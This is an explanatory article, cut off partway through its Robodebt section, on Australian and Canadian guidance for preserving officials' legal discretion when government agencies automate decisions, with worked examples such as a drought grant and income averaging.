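# Official guidance on keeping human discretion in automated government decisions: Australia and Canada, 2004 to 2026

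## Discretion in government decisions and how software can remove it

Automated decision-making in government is the use of software to make, recommend or prepare official decisions about people and businesses. Agencies use it to calculate tax, check benefit claims, sort visa applications and issue licences. Many of these systems are simple and apply business rules, which are written conditions that staff have drawn from law and policy. Governments adopt them mainly for speed and consistency. Automation raises a legal difficulty because Acts of parliament often give officials a choice, known as a discretion, so that they can allow for circumstances nobody foresaw when the Act passed. Software that applies the same rules to everyone can take that choice away, sometimes without anyone at the agency intending it.

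Australia's official guidance on this problem began in 2004, when an advisory body, the Administrative Review Council, issued 27 principles. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, now publishes the series of practice guides that followed. In Canada, a binding federal directive took effect in 2019. Both countries' guidance rests on a few ideas from administrative law, which controls how officials use their powers.

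### Powers that dictate the result and powers that leave a choice

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* in substance defines an administrative decision as one that an official makes under a legal power and that affects someone's rights, privileges or interests. The definition is broad. Examples in the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* include assessing an application for a permit or a benefit, appointing someone to the public service, authorising a drug for sale and opening an investigation into a person's conduct. Such decisions can be about people outside Canada or the government's own employees.

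Some powers dictate the result once the official knows the facts. *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, by the legal scholar Sancho McCann, gives the example of a dog licence in Vancouver. Once the owner has supplied the required information and paid, the city must issue the licence, and a court could order it to act if it delayed. The same by-law imposes muzzle and security requirements on aggressive dogs, including any dog with a known propensity to attack without provocation. Applying that definition takes judgment, because an official may have to decide how many incidents make a propensity, or whether a bitten child provoked the dog by pulling its tail. Two careful officials could lawfully reach different conclusions on the same file.

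Certain words in a statute usually signal that an official has discretion. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025) lists provisions that say an official "may" do something, offer a range of options, set a broad standard such as a "fit and proper person" or the "public interest", or require the official to be satisfied that some condition is met before deciding. According to the Ombudsman, the facts alone do not settle the matter in these cases, because the official decides how much weight to give each fact.

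Many laws contain both discretionary and non-discretionary powers. McCann gives the example of Canada's Income War Tax Act of 1917, which set a formula for the tax but let the minister decide a "reasonable allowance" for depreciation, one of the formula's inputs. A calculation that looks mechanical can therefore depend on discretion, so anyone who plans to automate a scheme has to check each provision for it.

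Discretion is also narrower than a freedom to do as one likes, because in McCann's analysis it always comes with duties. The applicant usually has no right to a particular outcome, but does have a right to an official who considers the case, attends to the relevant factors and can justify the result. The rule against fettering protects that right.

Fettering a discretion means unlawfully restricting it in advance, for instance by applying a rule that allows no exceptions. Officials may adopt a policy on how they will use a discretion and follow it in ordinary cases, but they must stay willing to depart from it when the facts of a case call for a different decision.

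The same rule carries a different legal risk in a computer program than in a policy manual. An official applying the manual can notice that a person's circumstances do not fit the rule. When a program applies the rule, nobody has that opportunity unless the designers build it in.

It is unsettled how far the law forbids automation. The Commonwealth Ombudsman advises that Australian courts have not yet given clear guidance on whether an official must exercise every discretion personally, and that agencies should avoid automating discretions until they have independent external legal advice. McCann takes a firmer view, arguing that an algorithm's results may be varied or unpredictable without involving discretion. The limits of that variation were effectively fixed beforehand, and no one has reasoned about the person concerned. On that view, an agency may hand the decision itself to software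 only where the legislature has left little or nothing to judge. The disagreement is about whether discretion is a range of permitted outcomes, which a good enough program might reproduce, or a way of reaching them that requires a responsible person.

### How software narrows a choice

Software can make official decisions, recommend them, or gather and sort facts for an official. All three uses were familiar in Australia by 2004, when the Administrative Review Council reviewed the systems that agencies used or planned. John McMillan (2007) described the Council's list in *Automated assistance to administrative decision-making*, a speech he gave as Commonwealth Ombudsman. The list included systems to decide eligibility for family tax benefit, to rank defence officers eligible for promotion, and to trigger consideration of a sanction against a nursing home.

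A hypothetical taxi licence shows what can go wrong in each role. Suppose an Act allows an official to license any driver who is a fit and proper person. The official may grant the licence, refuse it, or grant it for a six-month trial.

Software can limit discretion at the fact-gathering stage by omitting information that officials need. For example, an online form may ask only whether an applicant has a criminal conviction, yes or no. If the applicant stole a bicycle at eighteen and is now sixty, the official sees a conviction but not the offence or its date. The official keeps the full legal power to decide but lacks the information needed to use it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman warns that narrow questions, fields or labels can lead to a decision based on too little information, without anyone knowing that more was needed. When a system fills in fields from older records, a flawed entry can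 also pass into the decision without an officer examining it. McCann observes that software that sorts or summarises applications condenses what a front-line worker would once have read in full, and that choosing what to leave out is a policy choice its makers may not realise they have made.

Parliament may let officials grant an application, refuse it or allow a trial period. If the software's designers forget the trial period, an official who hears from the applicant and thinks a trial would be sensible has no way to record that decision. The fault affects every case the system handles, whereas a careless official would affect only their own cases.

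When software only recommends a decision, the loss of discretion is harder to see. The officer can still read the full file and choose any of the three outcomes, but the top of the screen shows a suggestion to refuse. Legally nothing has changed, but if staff accept the suggestion almost every time, it is in practice the decision. McMillan said in 2007 that officers tend to believe a computer system's answer. If the system had no record of a letter from a person, they would often trust that, even when the real cause was a data-entry error. He was drawing on the thousands of complaints his office received each year, which are good evidence that the habit exists but don't show how common it is. His example also concerned records, where trusting the system is more natural than it would be for a judgement about someone's character.

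Later work suggests that the habit extends to recommendations. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, took up the subject in September 2025. According to *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, the EDPS rejected the assumption that operators can always override a system. Operators may lack the independence, expertise or confidence to challenge it, and they may fear the consequences. The EDPS gave the example of Poland, where public employment services used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into categories.

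Courts have dealt with the same weakness where the recommendation came from a person. McCann cites *Muliadi*, a Canadian appeal case from 1986, in which a visa officer adopted a decision made by someone who had no authority to make it. The court held that the officer was entitled to receive information from that source but still had to decide himself. The reasoning applies easily to software, but it can be difficult to prove that an official made the decision, because one who has thought about a recommendation and agrees with it leaves the same entry in the file as one who has merely clicked "accept".

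In 2004, Australia's Administrative Review Council distinguished between systems that make decisions and systems that help officials make them, and it was much more wary of the first. Canada's directive covers both. According to the Government of Canada's guide, the directive applies to any system that contributes to an administrative decision, even if the system only gives a score or summary to an officer who makes the final decision. The taxi example supports the Canadian approach on this point, because the faulty form caused harm before any decision was made.

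### The devices that the guidance relies on

The guidance repeatedly describes five ways to preserve an official's discretion, though under varying names. The most direct is to limit what an agency may automate. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reports the Council's view that systems that make decisions are generally suitable only for the parts of a decision that involve no discretion. Under such a limit, software could check that the taxi driver is old enough and holds a driving licence, and an official would judge whether the driver is fit and proper.

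An exception route takes an unusual case out of automatic processing and gives it to an official. A rule can trigger it, for example by sending every applicant with a conviction to an officer, or the applicant can ask for it. Either way, somebody has to recognise that the case is unusual. Designers have to guess in advance which facts will mark a case as unusual, and if the form doesn't collect those facts, the people who need the route cannot use it.

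An override is an official's power to replace the system's result with a different one. It is useful only if both the law and the software allow it and staff feel free to use it. Figures on overrides are informative but easy to misread. If officials change one result in a thousand, the system may be very accurate, or the officials may have stopped checking the results.

Human review here means that an official examines a case before the decision is final. It is often combined with an override, but an agency can have either without the other. Staff may check each file for missing documents but have no power to change the outcome, or they may have that power but only ninety seconds per file. What Canada's directive requires depends on how seriously a decision can affect people. At the higher impact levels a human must make the final decision, and at the others the system may decide without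 direct human involvement.

In later review, the agency, a tribunal, a court or an ombudsman reconsiders a decision after it is made. The Commonwealth Ombudsman tells Australian agencies that people must have an opportunity to dispute any decision that a system made or helped to make, and that where legislation provides no review, the agency should offer one by a member of staff. Later review can correct a result that every other device missed, but usually only for people who know that something went wrong and have the time and confidence to complain. Reviewers also need evidence of how the decision was made, which is why the guidance emphasises the audit trail, a record of each step, rule and person behind a decision. If no official considered the discretion, the audit trail will contain no reasons on that point for a reviewer to test.

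### Who issued the guidance and what force it has

The Administrative Review Council's 2004 report was advice to Australia's Attorney-General, the minister responsible for the country's legal system. Agencies did not have to follow its 27 principles.

The practice guides grew out of that report. A working group drawn from several agencies published the first in February 2007, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman updated the current one in 2025 with the Attorney-General's Department and the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, which oversees privacy law. The current guide contains a long checklist for managers and project officers, with a statement that its items are "not mandatory". It also explains duties under the Privacy Act and administrative law, which bind agencies whether or not they use the guide. An agency can skip the checklist without penalty, but if its software fetters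 a discretion, a court can still find the resulting decisions unlawful.

Canada's directive has more force. The Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers that sets management rules for the federal government, issued it under section 7 of the Financial Administration Act, according to the Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021). It is an internal government rule rather than a statute passed by Parliament, but departments must comply, and the Secretariat that serves the Board oversees whether they do. Under the 2023 text, the consequences of non-compliance could include any measure that the Act allows and the Treasury Board thinks appropriate, and the text referred to separate lists of consequences for institutions and for individuals. The proposed wording in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024)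 left that section out.

The directive applies to systems that about 97 federal institutions developed, bought or significantly changed after 1 April 2020. A department that cannot meet a requirement may apply to a central review board for an exception. The directive does not apply to software for decisions that involve no judgement, such as checking that an applicant is at least eighteen where a regulation clearly requires it. Its definition of a department excludes the armed forces and, because of the agency's founding statute, the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects the country's taxes.

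## 2004 to 2007: Australia's 27 principles and the first practice guide

Australian agencies ran decision software on a large scale before anyone wrote guidance for it. The software was usually an expert system, a program that applies human-written rules to the facts of a case. *The Rise of Automated Decision-Making in the Administrative State* (2021), a post on the public law blog AUSPUBLAW, reports that the Administrative Review Council had listed a large range of users by 2003, including Comcare (which handles workers' compensation for federal employees), the Department of Defence, the Department of Veterans' Affairs and the Australian Taxation Office. CIO Australia's news report on the Council's findings, *Government review finds humans better experts than software*, also listed Centrelink, which paid welfare benefits, and the Department of Family and Community Services among the heaviest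 users.

Much of the appeal of automation came from the number of decisions agencies had to make. Centrelink conducted 4,402,527 reviews of eligibility and entitlement in the 2003 financial year, or about 17,600 each working day. The laws behind these reviews were also long and intricate. McMillan said in 2007 that the complexity of government schemes, more than the competence or integrity of staff, was the main cause of the problems people brought to the Ombudsman.

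Estimates of how many agencies relied on such software vary widely. CIO Australia reported that most federal departments and agencies had some kind of rule-based system. *Administrative Justice and the Rule of Law* (Perry, 2010) reports that Robert Cornall, then head of the Attorney-General's Department, put the number at eight in 2007. He may have left out simple calculators.

The Council's stocktake, which McMillan summarised, had sixteen entries, covering both systems in use and systems that agencies had only proposed. Some did calculations, such as a rate of tax or a veteran's pension. Others came close to exercising judgement. One would evaluate commercial tenders, another would assess the risk when a ship discharged ballast water, and a third would help an applicant choose which statute to claim under.

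Parliament had set up the Council under the Administrative Appeals Tribunal Act 1975 to keep federal administrative law under review and recommend reforms. Perry, a barrister who sat on the Council, traces that law to the Kerr Committee's 1971 report. The reforms that followed gave people a tribunal that could reconsider the facts, wider review by the courts, an ombudsman, and rights to reasons and documents. Hogan-Doran notes in *Computer says "no"* (2017) that the designers of these checks had human officials in mind. If software made the decision, it was no longer obvious who should give the reasons or whose thinking a court should examine.

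The Administrative Review Council published an issues paper, *Automated assistance in administrative decision-making*, in 2003. The Council's final report, *Automated assistance in administrative decision making* (2004), contains the 27 principles and went to the Attorney-General in November 2004 as Report No. 46.

### How an expert system reaches a conclusion

The interagency group that wrote the 2007 practice guide described three main parts of an expert system, in a passage that Hogan-Doran quotes. The rule base holds the business rules. The inference engine is separate software that combines those rules with the facts of a case. The user interface shows the user questions and passes the answers to the engine.

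The engine can use forward or backward chaining. Forward chaining starts from the known facts and applies every rule they satisfy. Backward chaining starts from a possible conclusion and searches for facts that would support it, prompting the user for any that are missing. Each answer determines the next question, so the user skips questions that the rules make irrelevant.

A rules engine that collects only the information its rules need can remove a discretion. Suppose an Act pays a drought grant to any farmer whose land lies in a declared area and who applies by 30 June, but lets the head of the department accept a late application in special circumstances. A programmer codes only the land and date conditions. If a farmer applies on 4 July, the date condition fails, and the engine rejects the application and stops. The interface has no question about why the farmer was late, because no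 rule uses the answer.

The two conditions are correct, so a test with ordinary cases would not reveal that the third provision is missing. In the report, the Council identified four features of legislation that lead people to apply it wrongly, which Hogan-Doran lists. Relevant provisions may be scattered across one or more Acts. Conditions may combine in complicated ways, with exceptions. Individual terms may be hard to interpret. A provision may also confer a discretion, and the decision-maker may mistake its width or use it in a way the Act does not allow. The drought grant shows how these features can combine, because a programmer who overlooks an exception in a distant section also removes a discretion.

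### The four principles on discretion

The Council organised its advice around five values of administrative law: lawfulness, fairness, rationality, openness and efficiency. The advice covered which tasks suit an expert system, the legal authority for a computer's decisions, and accuracy in turning legislation into rules. It also covered the records that allow someone to check a decision afterwards, and access for people who struggle with technology.

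Principles 1 to 4 deal with the suitability of expert systems and bear most directly on discretion. Hogan-Doran reproduces their text.

Under Principle 1, systems that make a decision, rather than help an official to decide, "would generally be suitable only for decisions involving non-discretionary elements". The word "generally" leaves room for exceptions.

Principle 2 has no such qualification: "Expert systems should not automate the exercise of discretion."

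Principle 3 allows agencies to use a system to assist an officer exercising a discretion. The system's designers must not fetter the officer's power "by recommending or guiding the decision-maker to a particular outcome".

Under Principle 4, any information that a system gives an official to help them exercise discretion "must accurately reflect relevant government law and policy".

For the drought grant, the first two principles would let software check the land and the date, and pay farmers who meet both conditions. The software could not refuse the farmer who applied on 4 July, because the Act leaves the refusal of late applicants to an official's judgement.

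Principle 2 would also rule out a compromise in which the software accepts every application up to seven days late and refuses any later than that. This would be generous to most late applicants, but the department would have decided in advance that nobody who applied eight days late could have special circumstances.

Under Principle 3, the official's screen may show the application, the farmer's letter and the words of the Act, but it must not suggest a refusal. Principle 4 applies to any summary of the department's policy. If the policy manual gives flood and illness as examples of special circumstances, a screen that presents them as the only two is inaccurate.

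### Why the Council separated deciding from assisting

The Council drew this distinction partly because of how Australian statutes assign responsibility. McMillan explained at the launch of the 2007 guide that nearly all of them give decisions to individual officers. Those officers must meet legal requirements such as a fair hearing, and explain the result if asked. When software produces the answer, no officer has considered the case.

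According to Hogan-Doran, an agency that programs a system to settle a matter the law reserves for a person has in effect failed to exercise the discretion. A court might also treat the programmed outcome as prejudgement or bias, because the agency had fixed the answer before the applicant applied. Either argument could succeed even if the result looked reasonable.

The same reasoning supports automation where the law dictates the result. An official who works out a rate of payment from a formula has no choice to make, so the claimant loses nothing if software does the sum correctly. According to Perry, a properly programmed system applies fixed criteria to large numbers of cases consistently, accurately and cheaply. Hogan-Doran adds that software has no personal motives, which reduces or removes the risk that an official decides in bad faith or for an improper purpose.

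The National Welfare Rights Network, which represented welfare recipients, thought the Council had allowed too much. It told CIO Australia that no "logic tree" could cover every possibility in discretionary decisions, given "the infinite variety of the human condition", and concluded that rule-based systems were not appropriate for administrative decisions. The argument is strong for discretionary decisions, and the Council agreed with it on those. It is weaker for a formula, because the legislature has already chosen to ignore most of that variety. In those cases, its strength depends on how reliably an agency can identify which provisions leave no choice, and the drought example suggests that this is harder than it seems.

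McMillan, who sat on the Council as Ombudsman, took a more relaxed view in the same article. He said computer systems should leave room for some discretion, but "the balance should be tipped towards accountability rather than discretion". He thought a system could decide on grants if there were, for instance, ten criteria to look at. Whether that fits Principle 2 depends on the criteria. Software can check ten yes-or-no conditions without exercising discretion. But if an official would have to weigh the ten criteria against each other, a program that gave them fixed weights would automate the discretion.

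### Where the line is hard to draw

The distinction works well when judgement enters only at the official's decision. But software often affects the outcome earlier, as with the taxi licence form, by finding the facts on which a discretion depends. Suppose the drought department gives the late application to an officer, as the principles require, but relies on an online form for the facts. The farmer was late after spending June caring for a hospitalised neighbour's cattle, and picks "other" from the form's menu of reasons. The officer sees a late application and the word "other". The officer makes the decision and the system only assists, but the menu has probably determined the result.

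This arrangement may satisfy the wording of Principle 3, because the system recommends nothing and does not openly guide the officer to a refusal. The menu arguably guides the officer by omission, a reading that better fits the principle's purpose. In the 2019 edition of the guide, the Commonwealth Ombudsman and other agencies listed automated fact-finding as a use of software that may influence subsequent decisions.

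Hogan-Doran notes that an official must consider the relevant issues even when a system doesn't bring them to the official's attention. The official is therefore legally exposed to gaps in a form someone else designed. Courts generally review only the final decision, but they can examine an automated step to the extent that it affected the result, so an error in the farmer's form could invalidate a refusal even if the officer who signed it was careful.

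Other entries in the Council's stocktake show the same difficulty. One system would trigger consideration of a sanction against a nursing home. An official keeps full discretion over whether to sanction each home the system flags, but may never consider a home it does not flag, so the threshold in the software works as a decision not to act. Another system would rank defence officers eligible for promotion. The ranking does not select anyone, but a list in order of merit would probably still guide a promotion board to a particular outcome. Under a strict reading of Principle 3, the department would need to present the officers' records without the order, which would remove most of the system's value.

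Even a neutral aid can influence a choice. The 2007 guide recommended that systems break down the factors an official should consider. A good list reminds a tired official of factors they might forget, but it may also lead them to think that nothing outside the list counts, or that the items appear in order of importance. Hogan-Doran warns that software may in this way frame the issues and determine what is relevant. The Council's principles make sense as a limit on recommended results, the most obvious kind of steering, but they leave designers to judge the subtler kinds.

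### Legal authority for a computer's decision

An agency also needs lawful authority to let software decide anything, even where no discretion is involved. Statutes typically give a power to a minister or senior official, who may delegate it to named officers or positions, and a computer is neither. According to Perry, the Council warned in its report that, without specific legislation, an agency might have no lawful way to delegate a decision to a computer.

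Perry, later a federal judge, developed the problem in a 2014 paper that Hogan-Doran quotes. Authority that passes by implication from a senior public servant to an authorised officer may not pass to a machine. It is also unclear whether the delegation would go to the programmer, the policy-maker, the officer or the computer. A program never acts independently of the people who wrote it, so "delegation" may be the wrong idea. If software determines only some elements of a decision, a court would have to settle whether those elements are separate decisions.

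Parliament can avoid these questions by legislating. Under section 495A of the Migration Act 1958, the Minister may arrange for computer programs under the Minister's control to make decisions, which the law treats as the Minister's own. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 also authorises automated decisions.

Such provisions authorise automated decisions but do not necessarily settle whether a computer can properly exercise discretion. The migration section covers any purpose for which the Minister "may, or must" make a decision, so on its face it includes discretionary decisions as well as mandatory ones. An agency could therefore have statutory permission to automate a decision that Principle 2 advises against automating. With that permission in place, an applicant can no longer object merely that a computer made the decision. The applicant might still argue that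 a particular power calls for attention to individual circumstances, and that these were not considered because the computer applied a fixed rule.

In 2007 McMillan advised that where legislation authorises a fully automated decision, the system should identify an officer who bears ultimate responsibility for it. Where an official decides with the help of software, he said, the system should record the official's name and the document that gives the official authority, and auditors should be able to check both. A tribunal or an ombudsman can then question the person named.

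### Correcting the system and checking it afterwards

None of the first four principles mentions an override. This makes sense for discretionary decisions, because a system that follows Principle 3 produces no result for the official to replace. An override matters when software decides alone. For example, if the farmer's application arrived on 28 June but a clerk typed 28 July, the system will correctly apply the rule to the wrong date.

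According to CIO Australia, the Council recommended that people keep ultimate control of decisions and responsibility for them. This implies that someone can correct the system, but that person could be a senior official in the capital rather than the officer who takes the farmer's call. In 2007, McMillan described a narrower safeguard, which was to design systems so that staff can manually check the rules and decisions. Such a check lets an officer discover the wrong date, but the farmer also needs an officer with the power to change it and run the application again.

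Garry Downes, then president of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, said such errors can arise when staff collect the wrong data or enter the right data wrongly, or when programmers write the software incorrectly. Perry reports that Downes also said the lack of complete paper records makes data errors harder to trace. To address such errors, the Council recommended a comprehensive audit trail and independent scrutiny of how agencies use expert systems.

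McMillan said an audit trail should be in plain English, record every step in the path to a decision, and identify any changes to the records and the officers who opened them. With such a trail, a reviewer could see that on 3 July a clerk typed a later date than the one on the form. The trail would be much less useful for finding the discretion missing from the first version of the drought system. It would show two conditions, one of them not met, and a refusal, but not that the Act contained a third provision, so a reviewer would have to compare the trail with the Act to find the gap.

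Perry identified a related weakness in later review. People who receive a decision can ask for a statement of reasons, but it is not clear how it would let them judge whether the automated parts were correct. The explanation "you applied after the closing date" is true and may look complete, so the farmer has no reason to suspect that an official could have accepted the application.

The Council also warned against harm to users with low literacy or without access to new technology. Perry described a case from around 2010 in which an online form's questions or information differed from the paper version's, which may have disadvantaged people who applied online. That risk affects discretion because people with unusual circumstances depend more than others on being able to explain them.

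### From principles to design steps in the 2007 guide

The Council wrote mainly for the Attorney-General and lawyers, but designers needed something closer to a project manual. In November 2005 the government formed the working group that wrote the first practice guide. The government's information technology office, the national audit office, the Ombudsman and the Privacy Commissioner prepared the text. McMillan counted 16 agencies as collaborators and another eight that the group consulted.

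The guide's intended readers included policy managers, business analysts, software developers and the officials who make decisions. It went beyond administrative law to advise on whether to build a system at all, whom to consult, how to connect it with older systems and who should own it. A checklist of 120 questions supported the advice. The checklist summary in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Assistance in Administrative Decision-Making* (2007) divides a project into six stages, from suitability, governance and design through accuracy and accountability to implementation and maintenance.

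In Hogan-Doran's assessment, the working group assumed that officials would continue to make discretionary decisions and dealt with discretion only at a high level. The useful detail comes from applying the general advice on rules, reasons and records to a discretion. The drought grant can serve as an example, starting again with an empty rule base.

Analysts first write the Act's provisions as business rules. McMillan said that a system should let people distinguish legislative rules from policy and procedural ones, and find the source of each. An analyst who has to record a source for every rule will reach the provision that the department "may" accept a late application, and will find that no condition in the draft corresponds to it. At that point the software should stop and an official should take over.

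The analysts then look at the department's policy manual, which gives flood, illness and bereavement as examples of special circumstances. A programmer might turn these into a rule that accepts late applications for those three reasons and no others. The rule would be quick to write and would handle most cases as an official would, but it comes from policy and is narrower than the Act. Under the guide, legislative rules take priority over policy and procedure. If the rule is labelled "policy manual", a lawyer can see that it cannot limit the Act.

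Testing gives the department another chance to notice the problem. McMillan recommended that agencies test scenarios during design and consult the Ombudsman and others about them. For the drought grant, the useful scenarios are those that the manual's writers did not foresee, such as the farmer with the neighbour's cattle or a farmer whose accountant lodged the form with the wrong department. If the software refuses both without showing them to an official, it fetters discretion. Testing only flood, illness and bereavement would miss this problem. Because the results depend on the cases chosen, there is good reason to involve people who handle complaints in choosing them.

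The designers next build the officer's screen. The group advised them to permit judgement "where relevant" and to ensure that the system "does not fetter" the officer. It suggested breaking down the factors that the officer should consider, with links to supporting material. McMillan added that the system should prompt the officer on the separate elements of the decision, especially those that need discretion. The officer might therefore see separate questions about the reason for the delay, its length, the evidence and any other matter that the farmer raised. Both the farmer and the officer need an open text box for that last question, because without one the breakdown could have the same effect as the three-reason rule.

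The officer then decides and records reasons. The group wanted the system to require a clear record in an official form that auditors could examine. In McMillan's broad reading, reasons may include the facts found, the weight the officer gave the evidence, and why the officer exercised a discretion one way rather than the other. For the farmer, a sufficient entry would say that the officer accepted the hospital letter, considered four days a short delay and therefore accepted the application. An entry that said only "Late, no special circumstances" would not be enough.

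If the system asks for written reasons only when the officer accepts a late application, refusing becomes the easier choice when the officer is busy. Asking for reasons in both cases removes that difference and gives a reviewer a written explanation to examine after a refusal, when the farmer is likely to complain.

Suppose, finally, that the software is wrong because the department has updated its list of declared drought areas but the rule base still has the old one. The system finds that the farm lies outside the declared areas. The safeguards that McMillan described at the launch give the officer some help. The officer can check the rule by hand and trace it to its source, and a named policy owner is responsible for keeping it accurate when legislation, policy or a court's interpretation changes. The agency should also have decided in advance how to resolve inconsistencies between rules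 found during development. Meanwhile, the farmer needs a payment. A manual route would let an officer determine the claim outside the system, and record why, without waiting for the programmers to fix the rule. The letter with the result should then tell the farmer how to appeal.

Maintenance is harder than correcting one list. Perry observed that a program has to stay up to date while applying amended rules only to the cases they govern. If Parliament changes the closing date to 31 July, starting next year, the system needs to hold both dates and use the correct one for each application. An officer with a paper file can ask a colleague which date applies, but the software will use whatever its last programmer specified.

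### The problems named at the 2007 launch

McMillan launched the guide in Canberra on 23 April 2007 with a speech that was partly a list of failures. He accepted that technology had greatly improved the quality, efficiency and accountability of government, but said his office often saw complaints jump when an agency introduced a new system, because testing had missed some problems.

The faults he described were mostly mundane. Agencies had programmed some systems badly or failed to update them. These systems sent letters to the wrong address, or several conflicting letters to the same address. Some recalculated a person's debt or entitlement when staff entered new data. Others merged information from unrelated files, or kept paying people long after their entitlement had ended.

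Some of the consequences were serious. People could lose financial support, or be wrongly assessed as owing money to the government or a former partner. An error in immigration records could leave a citizen or visa holder unrecognised and at risk of detention. His evidence again came from complaints to his office, and people who are overpaid rarely complain.

Most of these are failures of accuracy, and none of McMillan's examples involves an official who lost a discretion. One plausible explanation is that agencies had largely kept software away from discretionary decisions in 2007, as the Council had advised. Another is that applicants rarely complain when software skips a discretion, because they receive an ordinary refusal and do not know that the law offered anything more. The second explanation would apply to the farmer who was late, but complaint records cannot distinguish it from the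 first.

The speech also described a success at the Department of Veterans' Affairs, where a compensation system guided officials through more than 2,000 pages of legislation and over 9,700 rules. The system covered every stage of a claim, including medical evaluation. By the department's estimate, 30% fewer officers now decided 30% more claims, so each officer decided almost twice as many. Decision time fell by 60% and the department saved more than 60%. It also reported more consistent decisions.

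The gains are large, though the figures are the department's own and compare the system with manual processing. They do not measure how officials used any discretion they had. Greater consistency could mean that officers had stopped misreading the same rule in different ways, which would be an improvement, or that the system had narrowed their judgement about differences between veterans. To tell which, the department would have had to compare the reasons given in similar files before and after the change.

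### Whether agencies used either document

Hogan-Doran records that the working group took up the Council's 27 principles and reproduced them in an appendix to its guide. This is good evidence that the Council's work influenced other guidance.

Neither McMillan in 2007 nor Perry in 2010 offered evidence that the principles had changed any particular system. The 24 agencies McMillan counted helped to prepare the guide, which suggests interest in the subject but does not show that they later worked through the checklist. The Veterans' Affairs system cannot count as a result of the guide, since the working group used it as a case study. Perry reported that agencies were using computers in more and more decisions, and that Centrelink had granted 2.7 million claims in 2008–09, but did not name an agency that had added an override, withdrawn a recommendation from a screen or returned a discretion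 to its staff because of the Council's advice.

The Attorney-General's Department's *Administrative Review Council publications* is no more helpful. It mentions what the government did after some of the Council's reports, such as a 1985 report on censorship that led to new import regulations in 1990. The entry for Report No. 46 describes only its contents. Many other entries are equally brief, so the omission is weak evidence that the government neglected the report.

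The arrangements would not have produced better evidence of whether agencies followed the principles. The checklist was voluntary, and an agency could complete it without publishing the answers. The Council wanted independent scrutiny of expert systems, but an auditor would have needed access to a department's screens and rule base to check whether it had followed Principle 3. In late 2016, twelve years after the Council reported, Centrelink launched an automated debt system that filled gaps in people's income records with averages.

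## 2015 to 2019: Robodebt and the rewritten guide

Robodebt was the media's name for an Australian scheme to find and recover past welfare overpayments. The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, started it in July 2015 and moved most of the work to software in 2016. The scheme covered payments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, the country's financial regulator. It ran until November 2019, when the government announced it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income.

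Long before Robodebt, the department compared the earnings that people reported to Centrelink with the earnings that employers reported to the Australian Taxation Office. Glenn (2017), *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, a report by Richard Glenn, then Acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, describes how this changed after 2015. Before the change, the comparison turned up about 300,000 possible discrepancies a year, and staff had time to investigate only the 20,000 or so with the highest risk.

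### How the scheme raised a debt

Before 2015, a compliance officer handled each investigation and sent the person a legal notice requiring payslips or similar proof. If the reply was inadequate, the officer used statutory powers to get payroll records from the employer, then entered the pay for each fortnight into a calculator. The department's guidelines let officers spread a yearly income figure evenly over the period only after every possible way of finding the real figures had failed. The guidelines also warned that the result could be wrong if the person's income had varied greatly.

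From July 2015, staff processed 100,000 cases using a shorter method. They stopped asking employers for records and replaced the legal notice with a letter inviting the person to call. If the person gave no reply or an incomplete one, the officer averaged the tax figure by hand. A year later the department began moving this method into software called the Online Compliance Intervention, first with about 1,000 cases and then, from September 2016, at full scale. The department expected about 783,000 interventions in 2016–17, roughly 39 times the old yearly number.

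The department first filtered the matched records, ignoring trivial differences such as a missing "Pty Ltd" in an employer's name. It then selected cases partly by the size of the discrepancy and the time the person had spent on benefits. The software sent each person a letter, through their online government account or to their last known address, giving them 21 days to confirm their income online.

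If people entered their pay for every fortnight, the software based its calculation on those amounts. If they did not respond or only confirmed the yearly total, it spread their income evenly over the employment dates their employer had given the Tax Office. If they entered only some fortnights, it averaged the remaining income over the rest. It then issued a debt notice, often with a 10% recovery fee.

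### How averaging creates a debt

Welfare entitlements in Australia depend on income in each fortnight, but the Tax Office normally held only an annual total. Averaging turns this into fortnightly figures by assuming that the person earned the same amount every fortnight.

Suppose a simplified benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A kitchen hand has a casual job for four fortnights. She earns $1,600 in each of the first two and does not claim the benefit. The restaurant then gives her no shifts, so she claims for the last two fortnights and truthfully reports that she earned nothing.

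| Fortnight | Actual pay | Benefit paid | Averaged pay | Benefit after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,600 | Not claimed | $800 | Not claimed |
| 2 | $1,600 | Not claimed | $800 | Not claimed |
| 3 | $0 | $500 | $800 | $150 |
| 4 | $0 | $500 | $800 | $150 |
| Total | $3,200 | $1,000 | $3,200 | $300 |

With an average of $800, her benefit falls by half of $700, from $500 to $150. The software therefore calculates that she should have received $300 instead of $1,000 and owes $700, or $770 with the recovery fee, although she owes nothing.

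The error would remain if she had claimed in all four fortnights. Her pay in the first two would have reduced the benefit to zero, so she would correctly have received the same $1,000. Averaging would allow her $150 a fortnight, or $600 in total, and produce a debt of $400. This happens because pay above $1,100 in a fortnight cannot reduce the benefit any further, but averaging moves that extra pay into fortnights where it can.

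Averaging can also favour the recipient. Someone who earns nothing in one fortnight and $200 in the next should receive $950 in total, but averaging puts the entitlement at $1,000. Glenn noted that errors ran in both directions. His office asked the department how many debts were likely to be too high and how many too low, and the department replied that it had not modelled this.

In 2018 the department tested a leaflet that explained averaging through a fictional recipient, Susan, who earned $2,000, $800 and $500 in three fortnights. Averaging raised her debt by only $20, from $995 to $1,015. By contrast, the debt of Mr S, a casual security guard who complained to the Ombudsman, fell from $3,777.43 to zero once he gave the department more detail about his income. He said he had claimed benefits only when he had no work.

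### The burden on recipients and the checks that disappeared

Recipients had to supply information that officers used to collect, sometimes for work they had done six years earlier. When the online system began, the department's website told people to keep employment records for only six months. Some employers had closed or would not cooperate, and recipients had no legal power to demand payroll records. Other recipients did not see why they needed records. Mr S, for example, confirmed the tax figure online because it was the correct total for the year, and the software then averaged it.

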